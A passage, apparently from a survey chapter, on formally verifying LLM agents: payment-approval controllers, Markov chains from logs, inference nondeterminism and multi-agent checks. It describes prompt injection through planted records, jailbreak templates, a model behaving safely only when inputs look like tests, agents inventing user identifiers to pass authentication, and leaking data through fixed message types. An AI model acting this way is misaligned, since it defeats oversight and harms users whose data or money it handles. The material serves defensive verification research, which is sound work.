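People who choose the facts that define a state can overlook an important one. In *TriCEGAR*, Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) derive these facts from the log instead. At every tool call, their program records variables that the developer has selected, such as the number of steps so far, whether the tests have passed and which files the agent has changed. It then builds a decision tree of yes-or-no questions about these variables, and each leaf becomes a state.

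The program picks the questions whose answers best predict which tool the agent will use next. It measures uncertainty by *entropy*, −∑ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of situations in which the agent uses each tool next. If a programming agent runs the tests next in 50 of 100 recorded situations and commits its code in the other 50, the entropy is 1 bit. The question "have the tests passed?" might divide these situations into two groups of 50, one in which the agent commits 90% of the time and one in which it runs the tests 90% of the time. Each group has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the question reduces the entropy by 0.53 bits.

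This criterion can miss facts that matter for safety. The email agent sends a reply whether or not the confidential file is open, so a question about the file would not reduce uncertainty about the next tool. The tree would not separate the two situations, even if the log recorded whether the file was open. Choosing questions that predict leaks would avoid this, but that requires a log with enough labeled leaks.

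Koohestani and colleagues use the states to build a Markov decision process in which the actions are tool calls. The program estimates the probabilities of each call's outcomes from plain counts, and Storm computes the highest probability of success and the lowest probability of failure over all ways of choosing tools. Both figures assume the best choice of tools. If even the lowest probability of failure is high, the developer has good reason to intervene, but a low value is not reassuring, because the agent may choose its tools badly. Storm could compute the highest probability of failure from the same model, a more cautious figure.

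TriCEGAR is named after counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, which splits merged states when a counterexample is spurious. Suppose some recorded runs go from A through B to success, and others go from C through B to failure. The model then contains a path from A through B to failure, which no recorded run followed. TriCEGAR is designed to treat such a path as a sign that B merges different situations, and to split B with a new question.

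In ordinary refinement, the checker tests a counterexample on the real system. TriCEGAR would compare it only with the log, and a path can be missing from the log by chance. If a run has ten steps with two equally likely outcomes each, there are 1,024 possible paths, and a log of 1,000 runs would lack about 38% of them. Koohestani and colleagues therefore use missing paths to decide where to refine, not as proof that the paths are impossible. Their prototype builds the initial tree and checks the resulting model, but they leave refinement to future work. Each split would also divide the recorded visits to a state between two new states, so the estimates for those states would be less certain unless the developer recorded more runs.

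## Checking the program around the model

A chain estimated from logs describes an agent only as it was when the developer recorded the runs. A developer can check some properties without logs or any knowledge of the language model, because the controller enforces them. The controller is ordinary code, so a modeller can write down its states and rules exactly. This description assumes that the language model may return any output the controller accepts each time the controller calls it, and the checker tries them all.

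This check over-approximates the program's behavior, since the outputs that the checker tries always include the language model's real one. If the checker proves a safety property, the property holds at every temperature, after an upgrade to a different model, and even if an attacker controls the model through text hidden in a web page. The approach doesn't give probabilities, which would have to come from recorded runs or from the model's own distribution.

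*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) makes a similar assumption for a programming language whose programs can call a language model. It treats the model as an arbitrary function from prompts to programs. Such a function always returns the same program for the same prompt, whereas a free choice can vary between calls, as a deployed model's output does.

### A payment that needs approval

Suppose an agent pays bills, and a person must approve each payment. The controller has four states: "idle", "requested", "approved" and "paid". The language model can output "request", "pay" or "wait", and the controller treats any other text as "wait". The person approves or rejects requests through a separate form.

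In a careless version, the controller executes "pay" whenever the model outputs it. The rule "no payment before approval" is the LTL formula

(¬paid U approved) ∨ G ¬paid.

The part after "∨" covers runs in which nobody ever approves or pays anything, which U alone would forbid. The checker finds a violation after one step and returns the run "idle", "paid". It reports this run even if the language model skips the request only once in a million runs, or only when an attacker tells it to.

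In a corrected version, the controller executes "pay" only after approval.

| State | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| idle | Model outputs "request" | requested |
| idle | Model outputs "pay" or "wait" | idle |
| requested | Person approves | approved |
| requested | Person rejects | idle |
| requested | Person has not answered yet | requested |
| approved | Model outputs "pay" | paid |
| approved | Model outputs "request" or "wait" | approved |
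| paid | None | paid |

The program can now enter "paid" only from "approved", so the rule holds whatever the language model outputs. The checker needs to visit only four states to verify this, however large the language model is.

The proof is only useful if the model cannot approve its own requests. If the controller looked for the word "approved" in the conversation, the model could write that word itself. The formula would still hold, because the "approved" state would still come before "paid", but reaching "approved" would no longer mean that a person had agreed.

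The formula also protects only the first payment. Suppose the controller returns to "idle" after each payment, and a bug leaves the old approval in force. The run "idle", "requested", "approved", "paid", "idle", "paid" then satisfies the formula, although nobody approved the second payment. A stricter formula requires a new approval after every payment:

G(paid ⇒ X((¬paid U approved) ∨ G ¬paid)).

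### Requests that never end

The corrected controller violates another property, that every request is eventually answered. A request is answered when the controller pays the bill or returns to "idle", so the formula is G(requested ⇒ F(paid ∨ idle)). The checker returns a run that reaches "approved" and stays there forever because the model keeps outputting "wait".

Real models also run loops badly. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) describes a model that has to fetch several web pages and decides each step itself. It fetches the first page again, leaves out the fifth, or stops too early. If such a model makes each decision correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, it gets all 100 decisions in a run right about 37% of the time.

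A modeller could assume that the language model will eventually output "pay" and that the person will eventually answer. Model checkers support such *fairness* assumptions, and the property then holds, but the proof no longer covers every possible language model. Even a true assumption may not help much, because if the language model outputs "pay" with a probability of one in a billion per call, the bill will wait for a billion calls on average.

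A step limit is a better solution. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026), for example, uses a controller that selects actions until it chooses to stop or reaches a fixed limit. If the payment controller returns to "idle" ten steps after a request, every request gets an answer, whatever the model and the person do, though the controller may not pay the bill. The step count becomes part of the state, so "requested" and "approved" each need up to ten versions, and the model grows from four states to at most 22.

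### The amount and the recipient

So far, "pay" has no amount and no recipient. A person could approve $20 for the landlord, and the language model could then call "pay" with $2,000 and a stranger's account number. To the checker, this would be only "approved" followed by "paid", which the rule allows.

To find this error, the modeller has to add the amount and the recipient to the state. With 100 possible amounts and 10 recipients, there are 1,000 orders. The state "paid" has to record both the approved order and the executed one, so it has a million versions. A much smaller model is enough if the controller only copies and compares orders. One flag, "match", then records whether the call agrees with the approved order, and the language model may make either kind of call. The property G(paid ⇒ match) fails for the controller above. It holds if the controller rejects calls that differ from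 the approved order, or ignores the details in the call and pays the stored order. Checking a limit on total spending requires the actual amounts, because the controller has to add them up. A limit of $1,000 in whole dollars requires a variable with 1,001 values.

*Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) uses LTL formulas that can refer to a tool's name, arguments and return values. Its program turns a recorded run into a small model with Boolean variables and passes it to nuXmv, a successor to NuSMV. Each check covers only one run, not everything the agent could do.

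Real payment protocols have gaps of this kind. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) covers x402, MPP, AP2 and ACP, four protocols that agents can use to pay for services. It lists 40 previously undocumented problems across 86 test cases and 18 security properties, including missing links between what a user authorized, what the agent paid and what the seller delivered. It concludes that checking each message on its own is not enough. The problems are inconsistencies, and an attacker may not be able to exploit all of them.

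### Reading the controller from its code

To use a checker such as SPIN or NuSMV, someone has to write a model of the controller in the checker's own modelling language. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) builds the model automatically for the popular frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. In these frameworks, a developer defines an agent as a set of steps and the transitions between them. Agentproof reads this structure and builds a graph whose nodes have types such as "model call", "tool call" and "human review".

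To check that a person reviews every sensitive action, the checking program deletes all human-review nodes and searches the graph from the start. If it can still reach a sensitive action, such as a payment, it prints the path that avoids review. For rules about the order of actions, it combines the graph with an automaton that tracks the rule, as an LTL checker does. It never runs the language model, and it treats every branch as possible.

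In one example, an agent sorts emails into urgent and normal, drafts replies and sends them. A developer adds a drafting step for normal emails but forgets to connect it to the sending step, so every normal email gets stuck. Ordinary tests find this only if they include a normal email, whereas Agentproof finds it from the graph. Agentproof also looks for nodes from which the agent cannot reach any exit. An agent that reaches such a node will certainly get stuck. If Agentproof finds none, the graph always contains a way out, but the language model may never choose it.

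Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows that they wrote themselves. Of the workflows, 27% had dead ends or unreachable exits, and 55% broke a rule requiring human review. Because the researchers built the set to test the tool, these figures don't measure how common such errors are in practice. Checking took less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes.

Agentproof's results depend on the node types. For LangGraph, it infers these partly from names, so a step called "human review" that calls a language model could count as a review by a person. The path check also accepts one review anywhere before the payment, so it would miss a second payment made under an old approval. If an agent changes its own graph while running, the earlier result no longer applies.

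### Restricting the output to a finite set

The payment controller accepts three outputs and treats everything else as "wait". Many systems instead use an automaton, like the guide in the GPT-2 experiments, to block forbidden tokens as the model writes. If the automaton accepts only those three outputs, the controller cannot receive anything else.

A fixed list of calls limits the model to finitely many outputs. An automaton can also accept infinitely many outputs, for example if a call contains a free-text message of any length. The controller and the automaton together still have finitely many states as long as the controller doesn't store the message. In either case, the allowed outputs should include an option to do nothing, because a model that can only write "pay" can't decline to make a payment.

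Such restrictions guarantee the form of an output but not that it is true or appropriate. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, Dang and Ermon (2026) tested how enforcing correct form affects the share of correct answers. Diffusion language models fill in several positions of a text at once, so blocking tokens one position at a time doesn't work. If the output must be a two-character number, "1." and ".1" are both valid, but a model that chooses each character separately can pick a point for both and write "..". Dang and Ermon's method chooses all positions together so that the automaton always accepts the result. The table shows the share of correct answers from the 7-billion-parameter model Dream-7B at temperature 0.

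| Task | What the automaton enforces | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target number by arithmetic | Correct steps and the right result | 53.6% | 100% |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | Format and given digits | 36.4% | 92.4% |
| Function calls | The function's required format | 63.9% | 71.5% |
| Database queries | SQL grammar and existing table and column names | 52.7% | 53.0% |

Accuracy on the arithmetic task reached 100% because its automaton contains the full definition of a correct answer. For Sudoku, the rules for rows, columns and boxes would have required an exponentially larger automaton, so Dang and Ermon left them out and used one with 21 states. The automata for function calls had about 1,000 states, but they could not check whether a call used the function the user needed, and 28.5% of the well-formed calls were wrong. Dang and Ermon also warn that valid calls can be malicious.

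A well-formed call can also contain invented facts. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that handle customer transactions. Even when a monitor stopped 94% of the unsafe actions, the agents usually finished fewer than one task in 20 without a mistake or a safety violation, partly because they made up user identifiers to get past authentication checks. An invented identifier can have the right format, so the controller has to look up each identifier in a source that the model cannot change.

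### How much the agent can remember

The payment controller stores only its current state, a step count and perhaps a flag. In *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025) show that an agent's memory determines what kind of model can describe it. They treat an agent as a finite program with some form of memory, in which a language model chooses among the permitted actions. A *trace* records what the agent perceived and did at each step.

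| Memory kept between steps | Model of the possible traces | Can a checker always decide whether a bad state is reachable? |
|---|---|---|
| Buffers of fixed size | Finite automaton | Yes |
| One stack of unlimited depth | Pushdown automaton | Yes |
| Unlimited memory with free reading and writing | Turing machine | No |

A buffer of *n* items, each one of *m* symbols, has *mⁿ* possible contents. Combined with a controller that has *s* states, it gives at most *s* × *mⁿ* states. Three items and five symbols give 125 contents, or at most 500 states with the four-state payment controller. Ten items and 20 symbols give about 10^13 contents. A context window is also a buffer, with the vocabulary as its symbols, so the chain over all texts is finite but far too large to use.

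Koohestani and colleagues illustrate the three classes with an agent that books flights. If the agent only fills in a destination, a date and a budget from fixed lists, it is a finite automaton. If the user can ask it to check a calendar first, it may put the booking on a stack, check the calendar and then return to the booking. Subtasks can start further subtasks without limit, so there are infinitely many possible stacks, but the controller can read only the top item.

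A checker can still decide which states are reachable because a subtask's behavior does not depend on what lies below it on the stack. For each type of subtask and each ordered pair of controller states, the checker works out whether the subtask can start in the first state and finish in the second. With four controller states and five types of subtask, there are only 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 combinations to check. The checker starts with subtasks that can finish without calling others, uses those results to check the subtasks that call them, and continues until it finds nothing new.

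With a stack, the equations for probabilities are no longer linear. Suppose a subtask finishes directly with probability 0.4 and otherwise starts two subtasks of the same type, both of which must finish. The probability *x* that it ever finishes satisfies

*x* = 0.4 + 0.6*x*².

The solutions are 1 and 2/3. The smaller one is correct because the probability of finishing within a given depth of subtasks grows towards 2/3 and never exceeds it. A third of the runs therefore never finish.

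An agent that can create any number of files and reread them in any order can carry out any computation. No algorithm can decide for every such agent whether it reaches a bad state, because that algorithm would solve the halting problem. A real disk is finite, but even one gigabyte has 2^(8 × 10^9) possible contents, too many to enumerate. Koohestani and colleagues recommend limiting the agent's steps or storage, or checking a finite abstraction of the agent.

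Such an abstraction can be very simple, as in the payment controller. Even if the agent keeps unlimited notes, it can reach "paid" only from "approved", so the four-state proof still holds. A proof about a particular agent is still possible even though undecidability rules out a method that works for all agents.

The classification depends on several assumptions:

- The sets of perceptions and actions are finite, so a modeller has to limit free-text arguments or sort them into groups.
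- The language model gives every permitted action a nonzero probability. Otherwise, the automaton also contains traces that cannot happen.
- The agent has no memory beyond what the modeller declares. If the prompt contains the whole conversation, the language model can use information that the controller's states don't show.
- Situations that share an abstract state permit the same abstract moves.

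The last assumption is enough to describe which traces are possible. Koohestani and colleagues also claim that a finite Markov chain gives the traces their correct probabilities, but that is true only under probabilistic bisimulation, the stricter condition for exact merging.

### Tests of AgentVerify

*AgentVerify* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, treats the language model as an oracle that may return anything and the surrounding program as a finite-state machine with about 120 states. It provides 23 LTL templates for safe memory use, tool calls, requests to outside services and human approval. One template allows only tools from a fixed list, and another requires an outside service to return results within 50 steps.

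A formula can easily fail to express the intended requirement. For example, the template for human approval requires a person to confirm a critical action within *k* steps after it. If the label "critical action" marks the payment itself, a run satisfies the template even if the controller pays one step before the person approves.

The tests used an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, with 15 tools, in 15 artificial scenarios. Each scenario had a safe and an unsafe version, and the methods had to tell from the recorded run whether a violation had occurred. The score is the average of precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall (the share of violations found).

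| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| LTL analysis of the complete run | 86.67% |
| Separate conditions for each action | 80.00% |
| Hand-written rules, checked at each step | 46.67% |
| Neural classifier | 13.33% |
| LTL monitor, checked at each step | 6.67% |

The difference between the two best methods is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.43), so these tests don't show that temporal logic is better than simple conditions on each action. The LTL monitor did worst because many violations took more steps than its time limits covered. The best method scored only 78.00% on the harder scenarios.

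These results also provide little evidence about model checking, because every method analyzed recorded runs. Checking a formula on one recorded run is simple, but it doesn't show whether other runs satisfy it. To show that no run breaks a rule, a checker would have to search the finite-state machine through all its permitted moves, and the tests don't include such a search. Dantas and colleagues rate the study as having a high risk of bias.

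### Plans that a model writes

Some agents write a complete plan before they act, so a checker can examine the plan first. The state space is tiny, since a plan with 10 actions has only 11 states in a row. The hard part is translating the plan from English into a formal model.

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, gave this task to language models, using problems and plans from the PlanBench benchmark. The language model turns each fact into a yes-or-no variable and each action into a change to those variables that happens only if the action's preconditions hold. A counter steps through the actions in order, and the LTL formula `F goal` requires the plan to reach its goal. NuSMV then checks the result.

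Ramani and colleagues compared this method with asking the same language model whether the plan is valid. In the table, precision is the share of accepted plans that are valid, recall is the share of valid plans that the method accepts, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Method | No verdict | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.61% | 59.19% | 45.54% | 51.48% |
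| GPT-4o alone | 0% | 97.00% | 67.99% | 79.95% |
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 6.87% | 99.44% | 93.34% | 96.30% |
| GPT-5 alone | 0% | 99.65% | 99.65% | 99.65% |

GPT-5 reached an F1 of 96.3% with the checker, but it did better without the checker and took only a third of the time. The scores also exclude plans that received no verdict, whose translations usually contained syntax errors. Counting these plans as mistakes would lower GPT-5's accuracy with NuSMV from 95.89% to about 89%.

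NuSMV proves only that the translated plan reaches the translated goal. Because GPT-5 wrote the translation, the check gives no guarantee about the original plan that might justify the lower score. If GPT-5 omits the rule that "pay" requires approval, NuSMV will accept a plan that pays before approval. Ramani and colleagues found translations by GPT-5 that passed the check without fully matching the plan's intent. The format could also let a flawed plan pass. An action whose preconditions fail changes nothing, so a plan with an impossible but unnecessary step could still reach its goal. The high precision suggests that wrongly accepted plans were rare on this benchmark.

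Correct syntax is weak evidence that a translation is right. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which language models translate planning problems into PDDL, a standard language for such problems. GPT-4o's translations were valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8%. The best fine-tuned model got the meaning right in 34.2%. GPT-4o is an older model, and newer ones may do much better, but a syntax check alone would not show whether they do.

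A developer can avoid this translation by having the agent choose its actions from a fixed list. The developer writes the preconditions and effects of each action once, and the language model supplies only a sequence of action names, which an ordinary program can turn into states. The controller has to execute exactly the plan that passed the check. If a tool returns something unexpected and the agent changes its plan, the checker has to examine the new plan before the agent continues.

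## When a result about the finite model holds for the real system

A proof about a finite model holds for the deployed component only while the two match in how the language model answers, what text it receives, which states count as bad, and which other agents take part. When an agent changes its plan, the controller can detect the change and call for a new check, but other results stop applying without any such sign.

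### Identical prompts, different answers

Real servers can return different text for the same prompt even at temperature zero, where the output should always be the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which Qwen3-235B, an open model, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

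Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. On a server, that order depends on other people's requests, because the server saves time by processing several requests together in a *batch*, and the software divides long sums among the processor's cores differently for different batch sizes. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the same request can therefore give different results in different batches, even if the calculation is repeatable for a given batch. A chain whose state contains only the user's text leaves out part of the input, namely the other requests, which the user cannot see.

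Batching changes the chosen token only where two candidates are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared the most likely token at 32,640 positions when a small Qwen model processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The token changed at 320 positions with bfloat16 (a common 16-bit number format), at 45 with the more precise float16, and at none with 32-bit numbers. In another float16 test, every change occurred where the two highest scores differed by less than 0.05, which makes the top token at most about 5% more likely than the runner-up. At the bfloat16 rate of about 1% per token, a 100-token answer would have a 63% chance of containing at least one change if changes were independent, and everything after that change could differ.

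A repeatability test can easily miss the problem. With texts of 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 shifted the gap between the two highest scores at about 54% of positions, but batches of 32 shifted it at none.

Stored activations are another hidden input. An agent resends its whole conversation at every step, and most servers reuse the activations they have already computed for the repeated part. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect on 80 tool-use tasks, with requests sent one at a time to rule out batching effects. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability. With reuse, Qwen2.5-7B's output differed from the run without reuse in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and in 82.5% with weights compressed to 4 bits. When the researchers restored the stored activations to the same condition before each run, the results repeated exactly.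 The system is deterministic if its state includes the stored activations, which are not part of the request.

Whether such differences matter depends on the property being checked. On school mathematics problems, reuse made some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy, so an average over many tasks can stay accurate. The Frozen Lake check is more fragile because it records one answer per state, and a different answer on a single square gives a different chain.

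The probabilities in a token-level chain can also vary between runs. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times while varying the other prompts run alongside them. For about 90% of the token probabilities they recorded, the range across runs was below 0.01%, but for about 1% it reached 5%. The large changes affected probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9. With two candidate tokens, a small change δ in the difference between their scores changes a probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ. For δ = 0.1, that is 0.025 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.001 at *p* = 0.99.

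A modeller can allow for this by giving the checker a range for each transition, as Volk and colleagues did with the die in the fruit game. Suppose the probabilities of a leak and of another draft in the letter example can each be up to 0.01 higher or lower. The overall leak probability then lies between 0.111 (0.09 / 0.81) and 0.139 (0.11 / 0.79). A check with the original values would give 0.125, so it would accept a limit of 0.13 that the real component might exceed.

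Server software can also remove the variation at its source. When Thinking Machines Lab replaced the relevant operations with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *LLM-42* (2026) keeps the fast calculation and checks its tokens against a repeatable one. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained models to widen the gap between the top two scores. This reduced the share of answers that changed with batching from 53.8% to 38.1%, which helps in practice but does not provide a guarantee that a proof could use.

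The deployed system has to use the same fix as the system under test, and preferably the same hardware. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that the number and version of the GPUs also change the answers. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where a small early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

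### Updates and other changes to the component

A new version of a language model has new weights, so every transition probability in its chain may change. Estimates from a log that mixes versions can therefore be wrong for the new version. Suppose an assistant's old version leaked in 1% of runs and the new one leaks in 5%. A log with 900 old runs and 100 new ones gives a rate of 1.4%, although every future run will use the new version. A developer who labels each run with its version can discard the old runs, but then has to estimate the chain from only 100.

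Smaller changes sometimes need no new data. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes how to predict the effect of a local design change, such as an extra search tool, by altering the affected transitions and keeping the rest of the chain. This doesn't work when the language model is replaced, because nobody knows in advance which transitions will change.

Developers may not know that a model has changed. Fu and colleagues cite research on detecting providers that substitute a cheaper or less precise version of a model. Comparing answers to a fixed set of prompts can reveal this, but the comparison must allow for the normal variation between answers to identical requests.

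The work needed to repeat a check after an update varies widely. At two minutes per prompt, BEAVER would need about ten hours to recompute its bounds for 300 prompts, which is reasonable for a release test. Re-estimating a Markov chain from logs takes hundreds or thousands of new runs. The proof for the payment controller doesn't have to be redone, because it already allows for any output from the language model.

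Adding a safety monitor is also an update. Once a monitor has blocked an action, the agent's prompt contains a refusal that the earlier logs may never have included, so a chain built from those logs doesn't describe what the agent does next. Dantas and colleagues suggest that agents may behave especially badly at this point because such histories are rare in training. They cite a result about systems that learn by imitation. With an error rate ε per step, the number of mistakes over *T* steps can grow like *T*²ε instead of *T*ε if each mistake leads to less familiar situations. For *T* = 30 and ε = 0.001, these expressions give 0.9 and 0.03. Their explanation is a hypothesis that none of the surveyed studies tested.

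### Inputs that an attacker chooses

A chain estimated from ordinary use describes how the system behaves on ordinary inputs. Suppose an outsider can hide instructions in the records that the letter-writing assistant reads. A draft based on such records leaks with probability 0.3, needs another attempt with probability 0.6 and is approved with probability 0.1. If 1% of the drafts in the log used such records, the estimated chain gives a leak probability of about 0.128, barely above the original 0.125. But an attacker who can plant the instructions every time causes a leak with probability 0.3 / (1 − 0.6), or 0.75.

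A Markov decision process separates these cases by treating the input as an action. In each "draft" state, an adversary chooses between ordinary and manipulated records, and the checker computes the worst case:

*x* = max(0.1 + 0.2*x*, 0.3 + 0.6*x*) = 0.75.

The result doesn't depend on how often attacks happen, which is useful because nobody can estimate that for a new kind of attack.

Kapoor and colleagues apply the same idea to a single prompt. Their attacker has 18 jailbreak templates, which are texts that people wrap around a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. Kapoor and colleagues compute the bounded harmful mass for each template and take the highest value.

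| Model | No template | Worst of 18 templates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 |

Mistral-7B looks by far the most dangerous on plain requests, but the two Qwen models are worse under the attack templates, so results for ordinary prompts can't even show which model is safer against an attacker.

These worst cases cover only the prompts someone tried. Kapoor and colleagues also define the measure for attackers who write new prompts in response to earlier answers, and the measure can only rise as the attacker tries more prompts. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 10^106 messages of 20 tokens, so a checker cannot list the decision process's actions even though the process is finite. To reason about all prompts at once, the checker would have to solve the emptiness problem for the network, a problem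 that is EXPSPACE-complete for some types of transformer.

Testing randomly chosen prompts doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works, and can search for it.

The modeller could group prompts into classes, such as "ordinary", "known jailbreak" and "anything else", and make each class an action. The checker then needs an upper bound on the leak probability for each class, and for "anything else" the only bound available without further analysis is 1. To get a more useful result, the developer has to restrict which prompts reach the language model, for example by allowing only the 1,728 prompts of the fixed template, or restrict what the controller does with the language model's answer.

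### A model that behaves differently in tests

A language model can respond to any feature of its prompt, including features that distinguish a test from real use. Invented company names, an unusually tidy inbox or a date in the past could affect its answers. Suppose a model never leaks when its input looks like a test, but leaks in 5% of other runs. If 90% of test inputs and 10% of real inputs look like tests, testers will measure a leak rate of about 0.5% when the rate in real use is 4.5%, and running more of the same tests will make the estimate more precise but won't correct it.

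This is the same problem the email agent had, but the missing fact is now whether the input looks like a test, rather than whether a file is open, and the developer cannot read it from a log. The chains from recorded runs are particularly vulnerable to this problem because the workplace and household agents both ran in simulations, and no state in their chains shows whether the model's input resembled a test.

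Dantas and colleagues list benchmark contamination as a risk to all 38 studies in their survey. If a model saw a benchmark's tasks in training, its results on them may be a poor guide to its performance on new tasks.

Computing probabilities from the network itself gives bounds that include any effect of the prompt's wording, but the bounds no longer apply if the deployed prompt differs, even by a date. A developer can reduce the difference between checked and deployed prompts by checking prompts copied from real use. A more cautious modeller can add a yes-or-no variable for "looks like a test" and let the checker choose its value. This helps only if someone can bound the model's behavior when the variable is false, and tests may never produce that case.

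### When the labels are wrong

Even a perfect chain gives the wrong answer if the program that labels its states makes mistakes. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of harmful texts and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. If 0.1% of texts are harmful, then in a set of 100,000 it flags 90 of the 100 harmful texts and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The measured rate is 1,089 in 100,000, or about 1.09%, which is nearly eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flagged texts are harmful.

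The direction of the error depends on the true rate. If half of all texts are harmful, the same classifier estimates 45.5%. Its estimate is correct on average only when about 9.1% of texts are harmful.

Checking a property over a whole run increases the error. Suppose a run contains 20 texts and the property is that none of them is harmful. At the true rate of 0.1% per text, about 2% of runs violate it. With the measured rate, the checker computes 19.7%, assuming the labels are independent.

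If the two error rates are known, simple algebra corrects the measurement:

true rate = (measured rate − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01).

But the correction is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. The formula gives 0.21%, twice the true value, if that rate is really 1.1%, and a negative number if it is really 0.9%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 38,000 texts that people have confirmed to be harmless. The classifier may also make different mistakes on a new model's style of writing.

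For small probabilities, labeling errors can account for an entire result. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model as a judge and report a harmful mass of 0.004 for the Qwen models without templates. A tree of harmless refusals would produce the same value if the judge wrongly flagged 0.4% of its probability. Taking the highest value over many prompts adds a further bias, because it favors prompts where the judge wrongly flags harmless text.

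The bounds from BEAVER have the same limit. They are certain for the property "the classifier labels this text toxic", but a developer who wants a statement about toxicity itself also has to account for the classifier's errors. The email task avoided most of this problem because a program can compare an address with a list exactly.

### Several agents at once

Many applications use several agents that send each other messages. Five agents with 12 states each have 12^5 = 248,832 joint states, about 11 times as many as the fruit game. A checker can handle that many easily. Ten such agents have about 62 billion joint states.

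Messages increase the number of states. If each of the five agents has an inbox that is either empty or holds one of four kinds of message, each agent has 60 states instead of 12, and the joint model has up to 60^5, or about 778 million. The checker also has to cover the different orders in which agents can act, because a message may arrive before or after the recipient decides.

Real agents exchange free text, and grouping it into four kinds can hide important differences between messages. Suppose one agent reads a confidential file and sends a "status report" to a second agent, which publishes a summary. In the abstract model, the first agent never publishes anything and the second never opens the file, so both satisfy their own rules. But the status report may contain the file's contents.

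One safe abstraction flags every message an agent sends after reading the file as possibly confidential, and does the same for any agent that receives a flagged message. The model then includes every real leak, but it also treats a harmless "done" as a leak, so the controller may have to block most communication. Fixed message types limit how much each message can leak, but they don't prevent leaks. A free-text message of 200 tokens can carry about 3,500 bits, while a choice among eight types carries only three, yet 12 such choices are enough to transmit a ten-digit account number.

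Multiplying failure probabilities adds another assumption, that the failures are independent. Suppose one agent writes letters and another reviews them, and each fails to notice confidential data in 10% of cases. If their failures are independent, 1% of letters leak, but if both fail on the same letters, 10% do. Two agents that use the same language model may well miss the same things, so multiplying their separate failure rates can make the system look ten times safer than it is.

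Published work has only begun to address such systems. Dantas and colleagues describe one study that used automata and LTL to check a language model's division of tasks among robots for collisions and tasks in the wrong order. The study checked a single plan, not a conversation between agents. Of the seven verification and enforcement systems they compared, none explicitly evaluated safety between agents, and only Agentproof partly addressed it. They also describe two recent multi-agent systems, for disaster response and wildfire monitoring, whose developers relied on a fixed order of execution, strict output formats and testing instead of proofs. The analysis of agent payment protocols goes further in one narrow area, because it covers the user, the agent and the seller together.

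Dantas and colleagues warn that checking agents one by one misses collusion, failures that spread from agent to agent, and misplaced trust in another agent's work. Checking an agent separately is still valid if the check allows the other agents to send any message. The payment controller meets this condition because another agent's message cannot create the person's approval.

### Small open models and hosted systems

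Most of the studies with access to a network's probabilities or activations used models that fit on a researcher's own computers.

| Method | Language models in the main studies | Can an outsider use it on a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded trees | Open models with up to 70 billion parameters | Only if the provider returns token probabilities |
| Cells of activations | Open models with about 7 to 13 billion parameters | No |
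| Learning by queries | GPT-2 | Only with probabilities for all allowed tokens |
| Finite environments | Open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters | Only if answers repeat |
| Recorded runs | GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet | Yes |
| Checking the controller | None needed | Yes, with the controller's code |

A company that hosts its own model can use all of these methods, so lack of access is the main obstacle to outside checking of the most capable commercial models. Partial access is still useful for trees. If a provider returns only the 20 most likely tokens, a program like BEAVER can add the probability of the other tokens to its unresolved total, which makes the bounds wider but keeps them valid.

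The tasks also differ. The bounded trees covered only short answers, while each tool-use task in *Same Request, Different Answer* needed about ten requests, with contexts of thousands of tokens. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* left recorded runs from two well-known agent benchmarks for later work.

Some findings seem to depend little on model size. Fu and colleagues found similar variation in token probabilities across four Gemma models with between 270 million and 12 billion parameters. Accuracy and safety figures become outdated much faster. In Ramani and colleagues' study of plan checking, the score with NuSMV nearly doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5. A failure rate for a 7-billion-parameter model from 2024, whether high or low, is therefore poor evidence about a commercial agent in 2026.

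### The dispute over partial guarantees

No method that Dantas and colleagues reviewed is reliable, complete and scalable while also preserving meaning and usefulness. Anyone who wants formal assurance today has to accept a guarantee that covers only part of the system, and there are research results both for and against accepting one.

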